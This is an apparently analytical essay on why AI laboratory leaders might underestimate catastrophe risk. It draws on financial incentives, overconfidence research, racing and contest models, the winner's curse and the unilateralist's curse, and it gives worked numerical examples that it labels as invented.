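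The study is much weaker evidence about why they missed the bubble. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests don't distinguish between possible reasons, and that somebody who used all the available information rationally might also have missed it. Optimists about housing may have been more likely to go into securitization. Bénabou thinks the results fit his theory, since the people with the most at stake were the most optimistic. He also cites a study in which the banks' analysts understood fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell, but thought a fall was very unlikely. AI leaders could similarly agree about what a misaligned superintelligence would do but disagree about how likely one is.

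Probably no private purchase would reveal an AI leader's estimate of extinction risk as well as buying a house reveals a view of the property market. A homeowner lives with the loss after a crash, but nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. A leader who keeps his shares in an AI company may think the technology is safe, or may expect to profit before anything goes wrong.

### What AI leaders stand to gain

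AI leaders and their staff have far more money at stake than most of those managers did. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, and a stock market listing like the one Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 makes those shares much easier to sell. Shares can also give employees a reason to hope the company succeeds. Bénabou notes that Enron's staff held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have moved the money at almost any time before it collapsed, but most never did.

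Huang puts the risk at 0% and Amodei at 25%, though both lead valuable companies, so a downward pull from money cannot alone explain their estimates. Amodei may have resisted commercial pressure to give a low figure, or he may have been more worried to begin with. Or his stake may not push him towards reassurance at all, as critics of the gloomier laboratories believe.

### Warnings as marketing, or as a way out of liability

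These critics say that warning of catastrophe is good for business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to transform any company that buys it, and investors may not want to miss the opportunity. Talk of extinction can also distract from the faults of existing products, or help persuade governments to adopt rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

Critics usually accuse leaders of saying things they don't believe, but leaders' alarm could also be a sincere belief shaped by their interests. Someone whose status and funding depend on a danger has a reason to overestimate it. Running the company that will handle the danger responsibly must also be more flattering than running an ordinary software firm.

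Huang suggested that some companies calling for a slowdown may want protection from legal liability for harm their products cause, according to Financial Express. "They're actually not asking for more laws", he said, but to be "relieved of the laws we do have". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, defended the warnings that followed the Hugging Face intrusion as neither "over-alarmist" nor "self-interested".

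Some leaders voiced their fears before they had an AI product to sell. Altman published the essay calling superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat to humanity in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was founded. Musk was warning about AI by 2014, long before he started xAI. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting that year to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. So at least one large company saw talk of catastrophe as bad for business.

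But Altman could benefit from the warning even without a product to sell. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and fear of unsafe AI was a good reason to fund it or work there. Altman's essay is still evidence that he didn't invent the fear to promote ChatGPT, which came out more than seven years later. It doesn't explain why he repeated the warning in 2023, or why he had stopped by 2024, when his essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction.

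Most large technology companies have played the risk down, which suggests that they don't see frightening people as a reliable way to sell AI. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Two years later Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast, and Huang told The New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work. In September 2026, Financial Express reports, Amazon declined to back an industry-wide slowdown, saying that it did not see "a choice between progress and safety".

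This is good evidence against a marketing campaign by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about individual laboratories. Amazon sells many products to customers who want reassurance, and it has a lot to lose from new regulation. A young laboratory that needs investors and scarce researchers might gain from alarm even if Amazon would not. The large companies also have as much of a commercial stake in calm as the laboratories have in alarm. A slowdown in training would presumably reduce demand for Huang's chips, though this doesn't make his argument about liability wrong.

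A warning is more convincing when it hurts the speaker's own interests. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 delayed work on products it wanted to sell, which would have been unnecessary if its warnings were only advertising. Its reports on the Hugging Face intrusion are more ambiguous because they embarrassed the company but also publicized how capable its agents were.

The liability charge is easier to check, because a company that wants relief from existing law has to ask for it somewhere. None of the main steps Amodei proposed in September would remove liability by itself. Independent testing could do so indirectly if courts treated a passed evaluation as proof that a developer had been careful. But public warnings might increase a company's liability, since it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a harm its chief executive had described. The wording of the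 laws each company supports is therefore what matters, particularly whether passing a required test would protect the developer from being sued.

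## Whether overconfidence pays in a race

A laboratory that plainly intends to press on, whatever the danger, may persuade a more cautious rival to hold back. Without this effect, one might expect competition to correct a leader who underestimates danger, because acting on a false belief usually costs money, and companies with accurate beliefs should earn more and eventually drive the others out of business. Whether the overconfident laboratory gains from its rival's restraint depends on what its leader is overconfident about and who bears the losses from his mistake.

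### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguished three things that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five questions out of ten right, when she got three, overestimates herself. If she also thinks she came top of her class, when half the students beat her, she overplaces herself. Overprecision means being too sure of a belief. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain figures such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the true figure.

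A leader who gives his alignment team a 95% chance of success when the true chance is 80% overestimates the team, and so puts the risk of failure at a quarter of its true level. If he wrongly thinks his laboratory is more careful than its rivals, he overplaces it. Overprecision doesn't push a risk estimate up or down, since people can be too certain of either doom or safety. But it makes a leader react too little to new evidence, as when a developer holds a 5% estimate firmly without good grounds.

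People can overestimate their own performance while underplacing themselves, which means ranking themselves too low relative to others. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon put their chance of beating a fellow student at 6% on average. Moore and Healy argue that people make both errors because they know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects everyone, including herself, to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2. She senses that it went badly and lowers her guess for herself to 3, but she knows less about how the others did, so she lowers her guess for them only to 4. On an easy quiz, she would instead underestimate her score and think she beat the class.

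Controlling a superintelligence is presumably a hard task, so on this theory leaders should overrate their own laboratory's chance of managing it and overrate their rivals' chances even more. The theory doesn't explain why a leader would think that only his laboratory can be trusted. His belief could be motivated, for example, or it could be correct. Moore and Healy also report that people tend to overestimate very small risks, such as the risk of injury in a terrorist attack. If the true risk from AI is tiny, the same error could make leaders too worried.

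### How a mistake can pay

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, modelled two traders who speculate on private information and found that an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would earn if he were rational himself. His overconfidence works like a commitment, as it would for one of two companies that dominate a market.

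For example, suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one company overestimates the price by 3, and its rival knows this. The deluded company makes 6 units, its rival cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The table shows what a company earns.

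| | Rival understands the market | Rival is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Company understands the market | 16 | 9 |
| Company is overconfident | 18 | 10 |

The mistake pays only because the rival knows about it. If the rival kept making 4 units, the overconfident company would earn 13.75, less than it would earn by understanding the market. The table also shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's owners do better with an overconfident manager whatever the other company does, but if both hire one, each company earns 10 instead of 16. Kyle and Wang found that two investment funds can face the same dilemma.

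Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, a player benefits from some distortion in how he sees his payoffs, and that evolution or market selection will not remove this distortion. This is because a small departure from the best choice barely reduces a player's payoff directly, but it can change his rivals' behaviour enough to outweigh that loss. The helpful distortion is boldness in some games and timidity in others.

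A laboratory head could get the same benefit by pretending to be overconfident, if his rivals believed him, though they would probably find sincere overconfidence more convincing. Leaders therefore have another reason to sound sure of themselves in public, whatever they think privately.

### Two laboratories and a shared danger

A company that makes too much of an ordinary product bears much of the cost itself, but in an AI race the danger also falls on its rival. A small contest shows how much this matters. Two laboratories choose speeds *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each wins a prize *V* with a probability equal to its share of the total speed, and both suffer a loss of *c* times the total speed, whoever wins. The first laboratory's payoff is

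*V* *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *c*(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

Its best speed is the one at which going slightly faster would add as much to its expected prize as to its loss:

*V* *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *c*.

The second laboratory follows the same rule with *x*₁ on top. If both know *c*, each chooses a speed of *V*/4*c*. Each then expects to win half the prize and to lose *V*/2 from the danger, so the race is worth nothing to either. (Two laboratories that both crawled along at the same speed would each get almost *V*/2.)

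Suppose the first laboratory perceives only half the danger, and its rival knows this. The right side of the first laboratory's rule becomes *c*/2, while the second's is still *c*. Dividing one equation by the other, we find that the first laboratory goes twice as fast as the second, so it wins with probability 2/3. Their total speed is 2*V*/(3*c*), a third higher than before.

| Perceived danger | First laboratory's chance of winning | Loss to each from danger | First's true payoff | Second's true payoff |
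|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see all of it | 1/2 | *V*/2 | 0 | 0 |
| First sees half | 2/3 | 2*V*/3 | 0 | −*V*/3 |
| Both see half | 1/2 | *V* | −*V*/2 | −*V*/2 |
| First sees double | 1/3 | *V*/3 | 0 | *V*/3 |

Overconfidence makes the first laboratory more likely to win but no better off, because the extra danger exactly cancels the gain from winning more often. The overconfident laboratory speeds up by 78%, while its rival slows down by only 11%. The rival loses *V*/3, and the public, which is not part of the contest, also faces a third more danger.

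The payoff of zero is not a coincidence of the numbers. Multiplying the second laboratory's rule by the total speed shows that it always settles where the first laboratory's expected prize equals its loss. So the first laboratory breaks even whatever it believes, and competition gives it no reason to correct its estimate. Exaggerating the danger wouldn't cost it anything either. In the bottom row it wins less often, but total danger falls by a third and its rival gains. (This exact balance requires both laboratories to suffer equally. If the rival had more to lose from the danger, overconfidence would pay, and if it had less to lose, overconfidence would cost the laboratory something.)

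A leader who cares about finishing ahead of his rivals may still prefer the second row to the first. *Why Overconfidence Creates an Inefficient Equilibrium* (Soldà et al., 2021) points out that people sometimes accept a worse outcome for themselves if it raises their rank. Outsiders also can't infer the leader's risk estimate from his speed, because someone who thinks the prize is twice its actual size will choose the same speed as someone who thinks the danger is half its actual size.

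The result changes if each laboratory bears only the cost of its own speed, as it would if the main cost were computing power. Both laboratories choose the same speeds as before, because each extra unit of speed still costs them *c*. When both judge their costs accurately, each earns *V*/4. When the first counts only half its costs, it earns 2*V*/9 and its rival earns *V*/9. The first laboratory now earns twice as much as its rival, but slightly less than it would if it judged its costs accurately.

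Private costs can also make overconfidence profitable. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, showed that moderate overconfidence can give a contestant an advantage over an unbiased rival, and even in absolute terms. In the contest above, the absolute advantage arises if the overconfident laboratory is also the more efficient one. Suppose its rival's costs are 50% higher than its own. Underestimating its own costs by half raises its payoff from 0.36*V* to 0.375*V*, because a less efficient rival reduces its effort more readily. Ignoring its costs entirely would reduce the payoff to 0.33*V*.

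### Overrating one's own skill

A leader who overrates his team may slow down. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) studied contestants who know the prize and the costs but exaggerate the effect of their own effort. In a contest between two otherwise identical players, the more overconfident one makes less effort because he thinks he needs less to win. His rival sees this and makes less effort too.

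If the first laboratory in the shared-danger contest thinks each unit of its speed counts double, it expects to win 65% of the time but actually wins 48%, and total danger falls by about 4%. Underestimating the danger had the opposite effect, although both mistakes might be described as overconfidence.

With more competitors, the effect can reverse. Someone with four rivals doesn't expect to win easily even if he overrates himself, so his exaggerated idea of what effort achieves makes him try harder. If five equal laboratories all thought their own speed counted double, total speed would rise by 39%. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always attracts more entrants. Their related paper, *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (2024), shows that a player with either low or high confidence tries less hard than his rival, while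 one with intermediate confidence tries harder. So we can't predict whether a leader will race just from knowing that he is overconfident about his team.

### Racing to ruin without a mistake about danger

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why stopping together is hard for two firms that both know the danger. In this model, unlike their earlier one about pacing, each firm chooses only when to stop and can't restart. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

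If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes further than a firm would go if it assumed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Such a firm is as optimistic as possible about competition, because it expects to win customers from a rival that never responds. It stops only when the hazard reaches the rate at which advancing alone would raise its profits. The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

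Suppose that a firm level with its rival could raise its profits by 10% a year by advancing alone, with 2% coming from a better product and 8% from its rival's customers. Suppose also that the hazard starts at 2% a year and grows by 22% a year. One of the paper's formulas then puts the upper limit at eight years, by which time the chance of a disaster is 33%. The lower limit comes after about six years, when the chance is 20%. (The growth rates and hazards are made up.)

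Firms can reach the upper limit without misjudging their rivals. Each may know that its rival is advancing but continue because it would fall behind if it stopped first. Laboratories may therefore race as if they expected to far outpace their competitors, even when their leaders don't expect to.

Slow news of a stop makes the outcome worse, because the firm that stops first loses customers while its rival keeps racing and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If it is fast enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, but the firms may overshoot the upper limit because each would rather stop second. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

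Distrust is even more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Take a constant hazard of 10% a year. Advancing raises a firm's profits by 8% a year, its rival's progress cuts them by 4%, and both firms discount future profits at 5%. News of a stop takes a year to arrive on average. With these invented figures, the paper's formulas give the following chances that two firms, both in fact rational, race until disaster:

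| Each firm's confidence that its rival is rational | Chance that both race until disaster |
|---|---|
| Below 31% | 100% |
| 50% | At most 20% |
| 80% | At most 1.3% |

A reputation for racing on despite the danger can therefore backfire. In the earlier contest, a rival slowed down slightly when facing an overconfident laboratory. Here the danger is so high that each firm wants to stop if the other will, but a firm that stops alone loses customers and remains exposed to the danger. If it expects its rival never to stop, it does better to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh don't model mistakes about the danger, but a leader who sincerely saw none would behave like their crazy type. A leader who only pretended to see none could also frighten rivals into racing.

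Better monitoring lets developers learn sooner when a rival stops. This makes it safer to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow, but it also reduces the downside of racing until the rival has definitely stopped. At some levels of trust, an initial improvement in monitoring makes stopping together impossible to sustain, and only a further improvement makes it worthwhile to stop first.

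### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant ran an imaginary technology company and competed against one other participant. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

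The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who lost the race kept his smaller earnings however often he had chosen Unsafe. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, who later ran the same race with language models, argue in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that this rule makes Unsafe a real gamble.

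The expected payoffs below follow from the published rules and assume players make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, safe or unsafe. Each would earn 59 if both were safe, but a player who copies an unsafe rival may be doing so because they understand the game.

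Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference between the two, although people chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10%. They also expected attitudes to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, from cautious to risky. Those who picked riskier gambles were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe, but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.15).

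The rival's previous move predicted people's choices better. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect. In another of their regressions, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

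The paper's title overstates the evidence on falling behind. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate links a larger lead to more Unsafe play. The simpler regression, which averages over these situations, shows no clear tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

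The experiment still suggests that people can make unsafe choices under competition without being unusually fond of risk. It doesn't test overconfidence about danger, because every player was told how the risk worked. Two leaders equally willing to gamble could behave very differently if one put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 25%. Players also didn't have to weigh harm to others, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

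### Confident chief executives

Studies of ordinary companies offer some evidence that confidence helps firms innovate. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate counted chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options that a cautious person would have cashed in. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011), by Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe, applied this measure to large listed companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents when each patent was weighted by how often later patents cited it. The link was stronger in more competitive industries, and it held when Galasso and Simcoe accounted for lasting differences between companies.

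Their explanation is that an executive who underestimates the chance of failure is more willing to try something new. This seems plausible, but a board that has already decided to innovate might also look for a bold chief executive. If the explanation is right, a confident AI leader may well develop new capabilities sooner.

That wouldn't make him a good judge of catastrophe risk. A leader who keeps his stock options shows faith in the company's share price, but he can have that faith and still worry about what its products might do to the world. Patents also measure what a company achieved rather than the harm it risked. When an ordinary research project fails, the losses fall mostly on shareholders, so the situation is closer to the contest with private costs than to the one with a shared danger. Repeating the study on frontier laboratories would be hard because there are only a few of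 them and founders still run most of them.

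## Why the least worried developer may end up in front

A race can put an overconfident laboratory in front even if laboratories judge the danger correctly on average. Some will still estimate it too high and others too low, and if those with the lowest estimates build fastest, the leader will usually be one that has underestimated the danger. This can happen without any bluffing or wishful thinking. Economists know the effect from auctions, but nobody has measured it among AI developers, so the figures for laboratories below come from models and invented examples.

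### The winner's curse

Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on the same stretch of seabed. The oil is worth the same to whoever gets it, which makes this a common-value auction, but no company knows how much there is. Each relies on an estimate from its own geologists. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are too high, and the companies with those estimates tend to bid the most. The winner has therefore probably overestimated how much oil there is.

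This is called the winner's curse, an idea that Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces to a 1971 article by three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. A book extract in Fortune (2025) explains that the engineers had realised the auctions they won were not a random sample of the auctions they bid in. *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their hypothesis with a mathematical model and found that it holds much more generally.

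A group can be too pessimistic on average and still have a winner who is too optimistic. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. More bidders make the winner's curse worse. When John Kagel and Dan Levin ran auctions with small groups, the winners usually made money, but in groups of six or seven they lost an average of $0.88 per auction. Bidders should have bid more cautiously against more rivals, but they bid more aggressively. Managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students in a similar experiment.

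The evidence from real auctions is less clear. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, whom Thaler cites, studied 18 frequent bidders for oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found that 12 would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. But they calculated that firms still made profits. The winner's curse also has this milder form, in which the winner finds less oil than expected but doesn't lose money.

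Fully rational bidders avoid the winner's curse. Before bidding, they estimate what the oil would be worth if their bid turned out to be the highest, and they bid less accordingly.

### The lowest of five estimates

The same reasoning applies to estimates of danger, except that the lowest estimate is the optimistic one. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 10% and five laboratories estimate it independently, without bias. Their errors are easiest to measure in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. If a typical error is one unit, it multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

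With normally distributed errors, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 units below the truth. That gives log-odds of −3.36, or a risk of about 3.4%. The highest of the five comes to about 26%. So honest error alone could produce a spread similar to that among the heads of the real laboratories, whose estimates range from "very low" to 25%. The similarity doesn't show that error caused the real spread, particularly since the heads were estimating different events.

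If low estimates lead to faster work, the laboratory with the 3.4% estimate takes the lead. Adding laboratories makes the leader's mistake larger, as in the auctions. The lower of two estimates is typically about 6%, and the lowest of ten about 2.3%. Even if the laboratories were too pessimistic as a group, with estimates centred on 20%, the lowest of five would still be about 7%.

A leader who understood this could correct for it. If he knew that his estimate was the lowest of five such estimates, and had no other information, he should multiply his odds by 3.2, which would take him from 3.4% back to 10%. But he would have to believe that his low estimate had put him ahead, and he could easily think of more flattering reasons.

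Laboratories read much of the same evidence, so they probably share some errors. If three-quarters of the variance in their errors were shared, the lowest of five estimates would typically be only about 1.16 × 0.5 units below the average estimate, or 5.8% if the average is right. A shared error would then matter more than the tendency of the least worried laboratory to lead.

The example also assumes that there is a true risk to estimate. A company can drill to find out how much oil there is, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals whether the risk was 3% or 10%. One could define the true risk as the figure someone with all the evidence and perfect judgement would reach. But leaders who differ because of their priors may not agree that such a figure exists.

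### When one laboratory can act for everyone

An auction has one winner, who pays for his own mistake. A laboratory that releases a dangerous system makes others pay too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which several people can each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but they judge the action's value with some error. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is

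1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which each of five people has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act, so the chance that at least one of them acts is 58%. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is selfish or generally biased towards action, because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

Suppose that each of the same five laboratories releases its system if it estimates the risk at below 5%. If the true risk is 10%, each laboratory has a 23% chance of estimating it that low, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of the five will. The table shows how much some of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues discuss would help in this invented case.

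| How the laboratories decide | Chance of a release |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 72% |
| One laboratory, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 23% |
| Majority vote | 8% |
| They pool their estimates by averaging the log-odds | 5% |

Laboratories that can't communicate could each demand stronger reassurance instead. To bring the chance of any release down to 23%, all five would have to wait for an estimate below about 2.1% rather than 5%. A rational bidder lowers his bid for the same reason, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation. They suggest that people instead keep their own opinions but defer to the group, or to existing law, when they act. Microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They settled on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following February.

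A vote among laboratories might still lean towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A company that thought frontier AI too dangerous to build would have no frontier model, and so no say in a vote among frontier developers. Bostrom and colleagues therefore consider extending the vote to everyone competent to judge, or to everyone affected.

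The curse reverses when an initiative needs everyone's consent. If a pause takes effect only once every laboratory joins, the one that sees the least need for it can prevent it. The least worried laboratory might then be able, on its own, both to release a dangerous system and to block a pause.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support this hostility to people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents have often brought progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this. History also seems a poor guide to extinction risk, because no unilateral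 action has ever killed everyone.

### The most reckless competitor

The unilateralist's curse leaves out competition, which gives cautious laboratories a reason to follow a reckless one. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models several players who each choose how tightly to restrain a new technology. Looser restraint makes a player's technology stronger, but if any player's restraint is looser than an unknown critical level, a catastrophe destroys everybody. The danger therefore depends only on the least restrained player.

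If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and the stronger technology is more likely to win. A number α measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. A catastrophe costs each player 1, and winning is worth π, which may differ between players. Polborn illustrates a π of zero with a remark by Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project. On hearing that a bomb might set the oceans alight, Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. (He later agreed to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million.)

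In any equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restraint. The least cautious player determines the danger, so a more cautious player can loosen his restraint to the same level without increasing the danger. He does so because it improves his chance of winning.

The player with the highest π then determines which common levels can last. At any level, he has the most to gain from going a little further, so if he is content to stay there, everyone is. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to choose no restraint, because one player's caution would not make anyone safer. If strength is decisive enough, this is the only equilibrium, even if all players fear catastrophe far more than they want to win.

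Polborn also finds that two players are the worst case, provided that nobody values winning more than he fears catastrophe. With more players, a small advantage is less likely to win the contest, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. If the danger rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium short of no restraint has a risk of

1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*)/(απ)],

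where π belongs to the most eager player. When π is 0.1 and α is 3, this gives 6.7% for two players and 4.5% for five. With a more decisive advantage, an α of 30, the figures are 42% and 32%.

Polborn's players disagree about the value of winning but agree about the danger, so applying his results to laboratories that disagree about the danger is an inference. The first result still holds, because however dangerous a laboratory thinks the technology is, it adds nothing to the danger by catching up with a less restrained rival. The second holds in a simple case. If the laboratories value winning equally, and any two laboratories' estimates of the danger differ by the same factor at every level, the one with the lowest estimate has the most to gain from going further and so sets the limit for everybody.

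More generally, the laboratory that sets the limit is the one that sees the least extra danger in a further step. It need not have the lowest overall estimate of the risk. A leader who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely whatever anyone does has no reason to hold back.

Disagreement about danger can also change Polborn's conclusion about numbers. The next table keeps π at 0.1 and α at 3, and supposes that laboratories' estimates of the danger vary around the truth by one unit of its natural logarithm. The least worried of them then accepts the risk in the second column by its own reckoning, but the actual risk is higher. (This extends Polborn's example and is not in his paper.)

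| Laboratories | Risk the least worried thinks it accepts | Its estimate as a share of the true danger | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 57% | 12% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 43% | 14% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 31% | 14% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 15% | 9% |

Adding competitors makes each laboratory more careful, but also raises the chance that one of them badly underestimates the danger. In this example, the danger is slightly higher with five laboratories than with two, and it becomes lower than it is with two only when there are many more than five.

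In Polborn's equilibrium, the cautious players match the reckless one, so nobody ends up in front and an outsider could not identify the least worried laboratory by looking for the leader. But Polborn's basic model treats looser restraint as free. If players also have to pay for a stronger technology, those who value winning much less than the others do may choose to lag behind. Laboratories do have to pay for computing power and researchers, so a worried one might well fall behind.

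### Rivals who wait, and rivals who quit

A laboratory that understands the winner's curse might respond by waiting. In *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025), firms compete to be the first to invest in a project that is either sound for all of them or unsound for all of them. While they wait, each firm may discover that the project is unsound. If it keeps that discovery to itself, the others see only that it hasn't invested. A firm that is about to invest first must therefore consider that a rival may have held back because it found the project unsound.

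For example, suppose a project has a 50% chance of being sound, costs 0.7, and pays 1 to the first investor if it is sound. If it is unsound, each of two firms discovers this at a rate of 0.8 a year. When firms publish their failures immediately, they invest after about six months unless one has failed. When they keep failures secret, neither invests for almost 13 months, because the curse makes them wait for more evidence of their own.

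The wait exactly offsets the missing information. In both cases, somebody eventually invests in 43% of unsound projects, because competition pushes firms to go ahead as soon as they expect to break even. A planner who fears bad projects more than the firms do would prefer secrecy because it delays investment. This counts against simply requiring laboratories to publish alarming results, because that might only lead them to release sooner. But the finding depends on the first firm earning the entire return. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that more disclosure can be worthwhile when the second firm also earns a good return.

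The comparison also understates the problem with AI in one respect. An unsound project harms only the firm that invests in it, so that firm has more reason to wait than a laboratory whose mistakes also harm others. Competition can also shorten testing more generally. *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) finds that competition leads to less experimentation when researchers don't know whether a breakthrough is feasible.

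A laboratory can also learn from a rival that drops out, though perhaps too late. Moscarini and Squintani's *Competitive experimentation with private information* (2010) models two firms racing towards an invention that may not be feasible. Each starts with some private evidence and then sees only whether the other is still in the race.

Suppose a rival's evidence could be poor, middling or good, and the rival would quit after one year if it was poor and after two if it was middling. During the second year, the other firm knows that the rival's evidence wasn't poor and hopes that it was good. Each firm is staying in partly because the other is. When the rival quits, the surviving firm learns that the evidence was only middling. If the survivor was going to give up soon anyway, it quits at once and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

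Firms that are learning whether a project is feasible may take comfort from a rival's willingness to continue, but if they quit too late, they have only wasted money. Two AI laboratories that reassured each other in the same way would be risking catastrophe in the meantime. If one quit for safety reasons, the other would learn something valuable, but only after both had gone further than their combined evidence justified. If the remaining laboratory had very favourable evidence of its own, it would not quit at all, and the more optimistic of the two would continue alone.

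### Who has actually led

The simplest version of the argument, that the least worried laboratory always leads, fits the industry badly. Amodei has given the highest estimate of the risk of any laboratory head, but Anthropic is at the frontier. Altman and Musk also warned about AI before they founded OpenAI and xAI.

Worry can even be a reason to race. In Polborn's model, the prize is how much better it is to win than to survive while somebody else wins. A founder who dreads what his rivals would do with superintelligence sees a very large prize, so he may be the most reckless player in Polborn's sense even though he fears catastrophe as much as anyone. People who think superintelligence is near also tend to expect both more danger and more profit from it.

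A calm laboratory still needs money, computing power and talent to get far. The next table again uses the five laboratories and a true risk of 10%. It shows the leader's typical estimate of that risk for different correlations between a laboratory's optimism about danger and its speed.

| Correlation between optimism and speed | Leader's typical estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 (the least worried always leads) | 3.4% |
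| 0.5 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 8.1% |
| 0 (worry makes no difference) | 10% |
| −0.5 (worried laboratories tend to be faster) | 17% |

If the correlation between optimism and speed is 0.2, optimism explains only 4% of the variation in speed, and the leader is hardly more optimistic than the rest. Nobody knows the real correlation, or even whether it is positive.

The leaders may still have been selected for optimism before the race began. People who thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build presumably didn't start companies to build it, and investors who doubted it would be profitable didn't fund those companies. So the heads of all the frontier laboratories could be more optimistic than equally informed outsiders, whether or not the most optimistic of them is ahead. The same selection may affect who works inside a laboratory.

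### How to look for selection by optimism

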